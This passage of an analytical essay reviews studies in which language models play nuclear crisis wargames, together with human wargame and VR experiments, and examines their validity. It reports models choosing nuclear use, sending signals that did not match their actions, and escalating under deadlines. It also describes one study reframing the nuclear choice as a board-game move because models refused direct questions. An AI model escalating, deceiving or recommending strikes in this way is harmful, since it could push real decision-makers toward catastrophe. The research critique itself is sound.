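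The rate of nuclear use also depends on whether games or actions are counted. Each model used nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its own games, but according to the LessWrong critique the most aggressive model did so in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Both figures can be correct because each game involved many choices. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include at least one use. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a King's College London press release, can therefore describe nuclear use as "less common" than threats of it and also report tactical use in 95 per cent of games. Teams in the International Crisis Wargame wrote only one plan per scenario, so their 9 per cent rate of nuclear use is closer to a rate per choice than to a rate per game.

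### Rules that reward escalation

Territory went to whichever side chose the higher option, so a model that made a concession lost territory. It gained nothing in return, because the rules did not allow a settlement to end the game. Under the rules, strategic threats also won little territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models had access to the changes in territory but not to the numbers behind the options.

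The absence of concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", is much less surprising under these rules. It also partly reflects how Payne classifies the options. The models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, in about 7 per cent of their actions. This option sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis, which most people would call a withdrawal, but Payne classes it as the status quo.

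The published accounts differ on how opponents reacted to nuclear use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a tactical nuclear strike. In *AI Arms and Influence*, that figure covers every nuclear-level action, including mere announcements. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 per cent, in another. Nuclear use therefore looks even less likely to make an opponent de-escalate than the summary suggests, at least in a game where de-escalating means losing territory.

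Payne was surprised by how easily the models "grasped the potential of deception", according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder, but went beyond them in 60 to 70 per cent of cases higher up. It is unclear whether this deceived anyone, because the paper contradicts itself on when the opponent could read a signal. One passage implies that the opponent saw the signal before choosing an action, but another says the signal became visible only on the next turn, together with the sender's action. If the second passage is right, a false signal could damage a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the action that accompanied it.

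Accidents also make models look less honest than they were. In Payne's main example of a surprise attack, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose 725, describing its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident raised the action to 1,000.

The briefing may also account for some of the models' apparent personalities. Gemini often described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, and Payne calls the model "The Madman". But the models were given a profile of Beta's leader that already described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each.

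### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a fixed deadline between turns 12 and 20. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played against itself. Its average actions use the ladder's scale.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
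| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 played very differently when there was a deadline. Without one, it crossed the nuclear line in one game out of six, counting its game against itself twice, once for each side. With a deadline, it did so in all eight. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Claude's average action hardly changed, but it lost all three games against GPT-5.2 with a deadline and won all three without a deadline. In one of the games it lost, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

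The clearest evidence that the deadline itself affected play comes from a game about a race for mineral deposits, because its briefing mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. As in the final round of SIGNAL, a player could also strike on the last turn without fearing retaliation.

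Other deadline scenarios changed much more than the time limit. One described an imminent enemy attack and stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another stated that a government facing destruction had to consider all options, and mentioned the nuclear taboo in the same sentence. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the imminent-attack scenario when nothing enforced the deadline, but gives no figures. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would better isolate the deadline's effect.

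Newer versions have replaced these three models, as Payne expected would happen soon, so his percentages describe systems a government would be unlikely to buy today. The effect of deadlines is worth testing on the newer models, since a model that passes a safety test with no time limit might behave differently when time is running out.

### Off-ramps until the goal changed

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected their own AI players to escalate. In their game, a long-standing border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, has become a military crisis. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In the first case, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this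 time without demonstrations. In the third case, Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

The paper suggests that escalation may come from a game's objectives and not from a disposition of the model. Each case was run only a few times, so chance cannot be ruled out. The game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the absence of assigned goals and the free-form moves, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear which one mattered. The third case hints that goals mattered, because nuclear use apparently followed a change of goal while the moves stayed free-form. If so, models can choose a nuclear option without being given a menu of them.

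The goals also differ less than they seem to. Payne writes that his code gives the models no explicit objective, but his briefings described the consequences of losing in dramatic terms. In one, three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. Models could easily infer from this that they had to win.

### One decision at a time

Two studies published in August 2026 tested single decisions instead of whole games, which allowed many more repetitions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* posed each question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of its 151 scenarios concern escalation. In these, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

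Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of these answers, depending on the model. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference between countries may partly reflect real policy, since a quarter of the answers about China in a small reviewed sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

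Adding sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It significantly increased nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2, which had changed so much under Payne's deadlines, moved by about 4 points.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked the same question twice might therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat one time and to do something milder the other. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the listed options in a small sample, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or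 attached conditions to them, and only one of 40 included anything nuclear. The fixed list seems to have excluded some conditional diplomacy, but there is little sign that it suppressed nuclear recommendations.

### The same decision in Japanese

In the other August study, small changes in wording had much larger effects. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last round of a contest between two invented nations. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, nobody can retaliate, and the model is told that the leadership "expects you to WIN". The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game, which removed one form of restraint before the test began.

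Claude Sonnet 4.6 was either losing badly, level with its opponent or far ahead. When losing, it launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in both English and Japanese. When level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When far ahead, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when it was far ahead. Under the rules, a player that far ahead could also guarantee victory with a full conventional attack, so it did not need to launch. In its explanation in one Japanese run, GPT-5.2 noted that a launch had "no modeled cost".

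The language of the prompt could raise or lower a model's launch rate relative to English. When far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs, and every French and Portuguese run. Each percentage comes from 30 runs, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Touchent then used the position in which Claude Sonnet was far ahead, and varied the language of the prompt and the language in which the model had to reason.

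| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Touchent concludes that the language of reasoning drives the effect. The comparison along the top row is strong because only the language the prompt demanded changed, which rules out poor translation as the cause. But the ordinary English prompt produced launches in only 40 per cent of runs. Telling the model to think, reason and write in English raised this to 93 per cent, a bigger change than switching the whole prompt to Japanese made.

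Claude used moral terms more often in its Japanese explanations than in its English ones, and English runs with such terms rarely ended in a launch. This does not show that moral reasoning prevented launches. Touchent compiled the list of moral terms after reading the explanations, and the answer format put the action before the reasoning, so the model may have been justifying a choice it had already written down.

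### The model, its training texts or the game

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It reached the nuclear threshold in Payne's games in one of six without a deadline and in all eight with one. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation answers, and launched in almost every run of Touchent's contest. Its behaviour depended heavily on its task, what it stood to lose and whether anyone could retaliate.

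The game cannot fully explain the results either, because models behaved very differently under the same rules. In Touchent's English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when level or ahead, while GPT-5.2 always did. Training probably explains some of these differences. Payne suggests that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which enough pressure could override. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis almost in reverse, as the idea that RLHF produces escalation. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most in the 2024 study and had no RLHF, fits Payne's version better. But it is only one model, and nobody outside the companies can inspect how they trained the others.

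Panda and Reddie attribute their results to the text that models learn from. The classic works of nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it, while officials mostly keep their doubts private. Touchent's results could fit this explanation, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons gives more attention to the victims. League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames could fit it too, since France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But League and Dawson's players had presumably learned from much the same strategic literature, and they still found ways out of the crisis until Red's goal changed.

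League and Dawson propose an experiment to measure how much the game's design affects the results. Researchers would run one version of one model through one scenario in four versions of the game. Players would either write their own moves or choose from a menu, and would either set their own goals or have them assigned. League and Dawson estimate that this would take only a few hundred runs. If 400 runs were split evenly, each of the two comparisons would have 200 runs on either side, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. The same adjudicator should handle all four versions.

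This design would separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu of actions, but it would not isolate the effect of the model's training texts. To study that, researchers could play the same four games with a model before and after RLHF, and with copies given extra training on de-escalation and war termination. They should also test how these factors interact. An instruction to win might have little effect on a model that rarely launches and a large effect on one that hesitates, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single source of escalation.

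### Whether these are wargames

Panda and Reddie see a category error in model-only wargames, which treat nuclear strategy as a search for the best move. This leaves out what human players bring, such as professional habits and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers.

League and Dawson agree that the games provide much more evidence about models than about how people would fight. They still want to widen the definition from the study of human cognition to that of any "decision-maker". They expect teams of people and AI systems to make more decisions in future, and argue that a wargame without AI would then misrepresent those teams. This is a good reason to include models in wargames, but a game without people misrepresents such teams just as badly.

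The choice of word has some practical importance because readers may take the result of a "wargame" as a forecast of war. Even under the narrower definition, the models' tendencies are relevant to human games. Panda and Reddie themselves want language models to write scenarios, invent the events that put pressure on players and help the control team judge unusual moves. A model that tends to escalate could push human players towards escalation through the crises it writes and the consequences it predicts.

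## Whether behaviour in a game carries over to a real crisis

A result has external validity to the extent that it holds outside the study. Researchers cannot check this directly for decisions about nuclear war because they have no real cases to compare with the games. But they can examine, one at a time, most of the assumptions behind a claim such as "leaders would follow a machine's false warning, because players did". For the claim to hold, the players must decide roughly as leaders would and take an invented war seriously. The game must not push them to act more than a real crisis would, and their team must reach decisions as a cabinet does. The machine must resemble one that a government would use, and the players' trust in it must resemble the trust that officials build up over years.

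If six independent assumptions each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that all six were true. This estimate is too pessimistic for some purposes, because a false assumption may change how often players launch without changing whether a machine makes launches more likely.

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that wargames have high ecological validity, meaning that people behave in them much as they do in the real world. They give four reasons: games immerse people more than other methods do, expert players resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do, players interact with one another, and players face the consequences of their own decisions.

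All four reasons are comparative, and as Tecott (2022) points out in the largely favourable *Article Review 157*, a game can be more realistic than a survey without being realistic enough to support conclusions about real leaders. The overview *wargaming research* proposes studying the distinctive features of wargames separately, including immersion, human decisions and adjudication, to find out whether and how each produces reliable knowledge.

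### Players who are not presidents

Pauly's senior officials were more cautious than students, so students are a poor guide to how often officials would use nuclear weapons. They could still be a good guide to what makes nuclear use more or less likely. In the aircraft experiment, for example, West Point cadets and members of the public both followed a machine about as readily as a human, so either group's results would have predicted the other's. But only the cadets paid much attention to whether the adviser had been well tested. Researchers therefore need to test whether one group can stand in for another separately for each effect.

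Officials resemble presidents more than students do, but they still differ from presidents in some ways. A retired general is familiar with nuclear briefings but no longer commands anyone and has no office to lose. A president is elected, and may have thought very little about nuclear weapons before the election. Nobody in either group has fought a nuclear war, so their expertise comes from procedures, exercises and smaller crises.

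Game designers often rely on experts to keep a loosely structured game realistic. *Wargaming research* calls the claim that experts allow looser rules without a loss of rigour "largely untested". In interviews, professional designers worried about how experts are chosen and the biases they bring to play, but were unable and unwilling to address the first problem. A sponsor who invites familiar colleagues, for example, may fill a room with people who learned the same doctrine. A designer could run the same game with serving officials, retired officials and students, and report whether the treatment affected all three groups similarly.

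### When nobody will die

The lack of real consequences could make players bolder, because a simulated strike kills nobody. It could also make them more cautious, because a player who holds back and abandons an ally won't lose an election or have to deal with the ally's refugees. The games so far don't show which effect is stronger.

Defenders of wargames reply that players forget they are playing. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* quotes Schelling's recollection that participants came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". Strong feelings show that players cared about the outcome, but players could also have cared about looking competent in front of colleagues. Tecott considers it "still a leap" to assume that players think like policymakers who face the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions.

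Survey evidence suggests that the number of imagined deaths has little effect on whether people approve of a nuclear strike. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a 2017 experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who asked Americans about a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 US troops. About 56 per cent approved when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. Respondents might have reacted more strongly to real deaths, but a president would also see only a number on a briefing page and might be just as insensitive to it.

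Researchers cannot supply real stakes, but they can vary how real the crisis feels. They could present Aldria's crisis as a short text, as a four-hour team game, and in virtual reality with alarms and a countdown. If a machine's false warning raised the launch rate by 20 percentage points in all three, its influence would not seem to depend much on immersion. If the effect fell from 30 points to 20 to 10 as immersion increased, it might be smaller still in a real crisis, though the trend might not continue. Existing games already differ in immersion. Letchford and colleagues say that SIGNAL is less immersive than a tactical wargame because they built it to test hypotheses.

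Virtual reality does not guarantee realistic behaviour either. *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, a paper on pedestrians in emergencies, notes that few studies have compared people's choices in virtual and physical settings. One that simulated smoke in a hotel found that people chose the same exits as in the real building in some scenarios but behaved differently in others. Later studies of exits and routes found closer agreement. These researchers could at least check their results in a real building, though people in a drill also know that they are safe.

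### The Nuclear Biscuit

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality experience designed by the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt, tests how people make a launch decision. According to Princeton SGS's *The Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt wanted to learn which forms of retaliation people consider valid, and what information and advice influence them under stress. From September to December 2021 they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Weiner's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations.

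The participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president and learns that a nuclear attack is on its way. Advisers offer three ways to respond, and the participant has to choose one before the incoming warheads destroy America's land-based missiles. Accounts of the time available range from seven to 15 minutes. The participant is told that the warning is uncertain, and it may be a false alarm. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes needed to order a launch, and the participant never learns what happens next.

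Published accounts of the results do not quite agree. According to ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, Kütt told the Guardian in December 2021 that most people so far had chosen an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two thirds, which would mean a third did not. Kütt may have been describing an early group of participants, or the two accounts may combine the three studies differently. Readers should eventually be able to count the responses themselves, because Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, with release set for 1 December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

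Weiner concludes that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally about an incoming strike. The interviews partly support this, since participants found things unclear and wished they knew more, but felt pressure to decide anyway. The launch rate alone does not show that they were irrational, because someone who believed the warning and accepted US doctrine could have had reasons to retaliate. Weiner also argues that people in a crisis fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets instead of human lives. Comparing students with Washington professionals would help to test this, because the students have had less time to learn those habits, but the public summaries do not give separate figures for the two groups.

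The Nuclear Biscuit also had an educational purpose. Weiner and Kütt designed it in cooperation with Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and helped fund the project. They demonstrated it at the Munich Security Conference in 2020, and in January 2022 to politicians from both US parties and more than 30 senior congressional staff, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. Richard Burt, a former US arms negotiator, said that people leave it changed. Tecott warns that designers who want to make players more worried about escalation may build a different game from those who want to measure it. This is a good reason for another team to build its own version, though it is not evidence that Weiner and Kütt biased their results.

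### A menu without a way out

The list of options may explain part of the launch rate in any such game. Weiner tested this in a survey experiment in which some people saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others saw the same strikes and an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, and the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Apparently it did not occur to them that they could refuse every strike unless the list said so.

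Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and their colleagues found a related effect when they offered people a choice between no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing two million. More people chose the smaller strike when the larger one was also an option, because it looked better by comparison. Scientific American reports that people who had rejected a strike when they had only two choices often switched to the smaller one.

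These effects can be large enough to change the main result. Suppose two thirds of participants launch when the briefing lists only strikes, and a quarter of those who launch would choose "do not launch" if it were listed. Adding that option would reduce the launch rate from two thirds to one half.

This does not necessarily make the original rate wrong. Weiner notes that a real president's advisers might not mention the option of doing nothing. If they didn't, a game that left it out would reproduce a real source of pressure, and one that included it would make presidents look more restrained than they are. The designer needs to know what the real briefing contains, or run both versions of the game.

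Other pressures exist only in games. Someone who volunteers for a simulation of nuclear war expects an attack, while a real warning would probably reach officers on an ordinary shift who were not expecting one. Researchers could hide the subject of the game, for example by running several uneventful turns about trade before the first alarm.

### Five people in a room and one president

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* argues that teams represent real decisions better than individuals do, because advisers and group discussion influence a leader. But a team also needs a rule for settling disagreements, and that rule can affect the outcome as much as the choice of players does. Suppose each of Aldria's five cabinet members has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a strike, independently of the others. If the president alone decides, Aldria strikes in 30 per cent of crises. If a majority decides, it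 strikes in about 16 per cent, and if all five must agree, it strikes in about 0.2 per cent.

The US president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. When a team in the International Crisis Wargame "impeached" its head of state, the majority used a power that no American cabinet would have during a missile attack. Discussion might still have changed the president's mind, but the game could not show how often a president would hold out against everyone else. A game about an American launch decision should let one player overrule the rest.

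Real advisers also know one another. A defence minister may have argued with the foreign minister for years and may owe their career to the president. Researchers could ask whole offices to play together and compare them with teams of strangers from similar offices. If both kinds of team responded to a machine in the same way, the usual practice of using strangers would be easier to defend.

### A machine that somebody chose

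When researchers script a machine's advice for a game, they also choose how often it is wrong, which affects how much players should trust it. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If a severe crisis raises that chance to one in a hundred, about 99 alarms in a hundred are real. Players who learn from a game that half of all alarms are false would trust the system far too much in the first case and far too little in the second.

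The Israeli researchers could copy a real targeting system, but designers of nuclear games mostly have to guess what a secret machine shows and who sees it first. A president might never see the screen, and an officer could report an estimate of 83 per cent as "high confidence", so the president would not know how uncertain the estimate was. Testing several plausible displays would show whether such details matter. Officials with access to a real system could also repeat a published experiment on it and disclose only whether the result was the same.

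Anyone can test a commercial language model, but its maker may replace it within months. Repeating the test on each new version gives only limited evidence about later ones. Suppose five successive versions all become more aggressive when there is a deadline. Even if the versions were independent samples, the true share of versions with this tendency could be as low as 55 per cent. They are not independent, because a company usually builds each model with methods similar to those it used for the previous one, so the tendency may persist for a while and then vanish when the company changes its training.

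Findings about people may last longer than findings about a particular model. If players trust any adviser that gives a precise number, that result could remain useful after the model that supplied the number is no longer in use. For this reason, prepared text can be better than a current model in a study of human reactions.

### Trust over years and opponents who learn

A game that lasts an afternoon is too short for players to learn how reliable a good machine is. If the machine makes one error in a hundred, about 90 per cent of players who receive ten pieces of advice will see no errors. An officer who consults it ten times a day for 250 days a year will see about 25 errors in that year. Some officers will learn in which situations it tends to be wrong, while others will decide that the errors are harmless and stop checking. To make players likely to encounter errors, designers must make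 the machine less reliable than the real one, which gives players good reason to trust it less.

People who use a machine for a long time can also lose abilities they no longer practise, which Rautenbach calls de-skilling. A game would not show this effect if its players had only just started using the machine. Researchers could measure it by following ordinary air defence crews for a year after they receive new software, and occasionally giving them a task with the software switched off. The crews would be doing their real jobs, although their decisions would not be nuclear ones.

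The other government also has time to learn. Suppose Aldria's software treats the departure of more than ten missile launchers as a sign of attack. Once Corvan discovers this, it can send out nine at a time to avoid an alarm. It can also send out empty launchers every week until Aldria's officers stop believing the warnings. Aldria may then change the software, and Corvan may start testing it again. A single session leaves little time for this, and a scripted opponent like Purple State in the CSIS exercises cannot learn at all.

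A long series of linked games, in which each side studies the records of earlier rounds before the next, would come closer to a real crisis. But it would be expensive, because each series would count as only one observation. For now, the experiments mostly show how people react to a machine that is new to them and that no enemy has had time to exploit.

### Validation when the event has never happened

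Wargames can produce useful knowledge, but they can also produce what Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, called "valid-looking garbage". The usual way to tell the difference is to compare predictions with events, which is sometimes possible for conventional wars. Curry (2020), in *Professional Wargaming*, drew on ten years of research into past games and found that many contained major errors. Curry infers that current games about future wars are similarly flawed, but still considers wargames invaluable. A game with mistakes in it may still train officers well, so the long and successful use of wargames in training is weak evidence that their results are accurate.

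Researchers have no nuclear war to check their results against, but they can compare methods that have different weaknesses. *wargaming research* describes a project on cyber conflict that drew hypotheses from wargames with students and security professionals, then tested them in a large online survey experiment. Its main conclusion was that rival states mostly prefer a limited cyber response that tests the other side's resolve. When two methods agree, the result is less likely to come from the peculiarities of either one. But players and survey respondents both faced invented crises, so any error caused by the lack of real stakes could appear in both. A disagreement, like the one between SIGNAL and its companion survey, shows that at least one method is a poor guide to real behaviour, but it doesn't show which one.

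Researchers can also replay a historical crisis under invented names. They could disguise the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999, for example, and compare the players' alerts, threats and offers with the recorded ones. A close match would show that the game reproduces some of what real governments do below the nuclear threshold. A poor match would be harder to interpret, since the real crisis happened only once and could have gone differently. Past crises also provide little evidence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if one such crisis in ten led to nuclear war, there would be about a 35 per cent chance of ten in a row ending without one.

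Researchers can also use a game to predict behaviour that they can observe outside it. Suppose Aldrian cabinets with a machine adviser ask for the original satellite pictures half as often as cabinets without one. The researchers could publish a prediction that air-defence crews will ask for raw radar data less often once they have similar software, then watch the crews' exercises. A correct prediction would support one step in the argument with evidence from people at work, but it would not show that the crews made worse decisions or that a president would check as little as they do.

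Repeating a game with new players and systems tests how widely a result holds. If Indian, Chinese and Russian officials reacted to a machine as Americans did, the result would probably not depend on American training. A different research team should run some of the repetitions, because the original designers may repeat the same mistake in each game. Tecott adds that the scenario should change, since people may behave differently when a crisis has a different cause. However many times a game is repeated, it still lacks the stakes of a real crisis.

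### A direction without a forecast

Defenders of wargames answer most of these doubts by arguing that a game can show what makes escalation more likely, or how it does so, without predicting how often escalation will happen. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that games are better at explaining why outcomes occurred than at predicting them. This reply is correct if a specific condition is met.

Let *G*₁ and *G*₀ be the shares of players who launch with and without a machine adviser, and let *R*₁ and *R*₀ be the shares of real leaders who would launch in the same two situations. The game's error is *b*₁ = *R*₁ − *G*₁ with the machine and *b*₀ = *R*₀ − *G*₀ without it. The real effect of the machine is then

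*R*₁ − *R*₀ = (*G*₁ − *G*₀) + (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

A game can overstate how often people would launch and still measure a machine's effect correctly, provided it overstates launches equally with and without the machine. Suppose 35 per cent of players launch with the machine and 20 per cent without it. If the lack of real stakes raises both rates by 10 points, the true figures are 25 and 10 per cent, and the machine still adds 15 points. But if players followed the machine mainly because nothing was at stake, the game might overstate launches by 30 points with the machine and by 10 without it. The true figures would then be 5 and 10 per cent, and a real machine would make launches less likely. The game gets the direction of the effect right only if the difference between its two errors is smaller than the effect it measures.

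The reply is therefore strongest when researchers have varied the stakes, the players and the options available, and the effect has stayed in the same direction. Its strength also depends on the decision the result is meant to inform. Weiner wants presidential briefings to present the option not to launch as prominently as the strikes. This change would take almost no money or effort and is worth making if it makes an unwise launch even slightly less likely, so knowing the direction of the effect is enough. A government deciding whether to install a machine that prevents some false alarms but misleads leaders at other times needs to know the size of both effects.

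Claims about mechanisms require less evidence, because one good example can show that a route to escalation is possible. Banks argues in *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means* that most wargames struggle to meet experimental standards but can explain a single outcome in detail or reveal how several causes combine. Panda and Reddie's examples of such questions include which intelligence players ignore and whether working in a team makes them more or less aggressive. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* (2024) treats a wargame as an immersive thought experiment, in which players use what they know to work out what could happen.

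On that view, a game is only as good as its rules and the players' knowledge. One cabinet in the International Crisis Wargame let lower commanders retaliate if hackers cut off the capital. The players came up with this idea themselves, and a real government could plausibly think of it too. The hacks planned by teams that had no exploit are weaker evidence, because the form listed hacking as an option for every team. A mechanism is more convincing if players still find it after the designers remove anything that might have suggested it.

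Tecott objects that defenders of wargaming cannot give up prediction altogether. If a game reveals a real cause of escalation, it should help people judge what is likely to happen when that cause is present. The claim that a machine makes leaders more willing to launch is a prediction, even without a number. Those who defend the claim should therefore say in advance what they expect to see in the next game, in a military exercise or in a crisis that stops short of war, and which result would persuade them that they were wrong.
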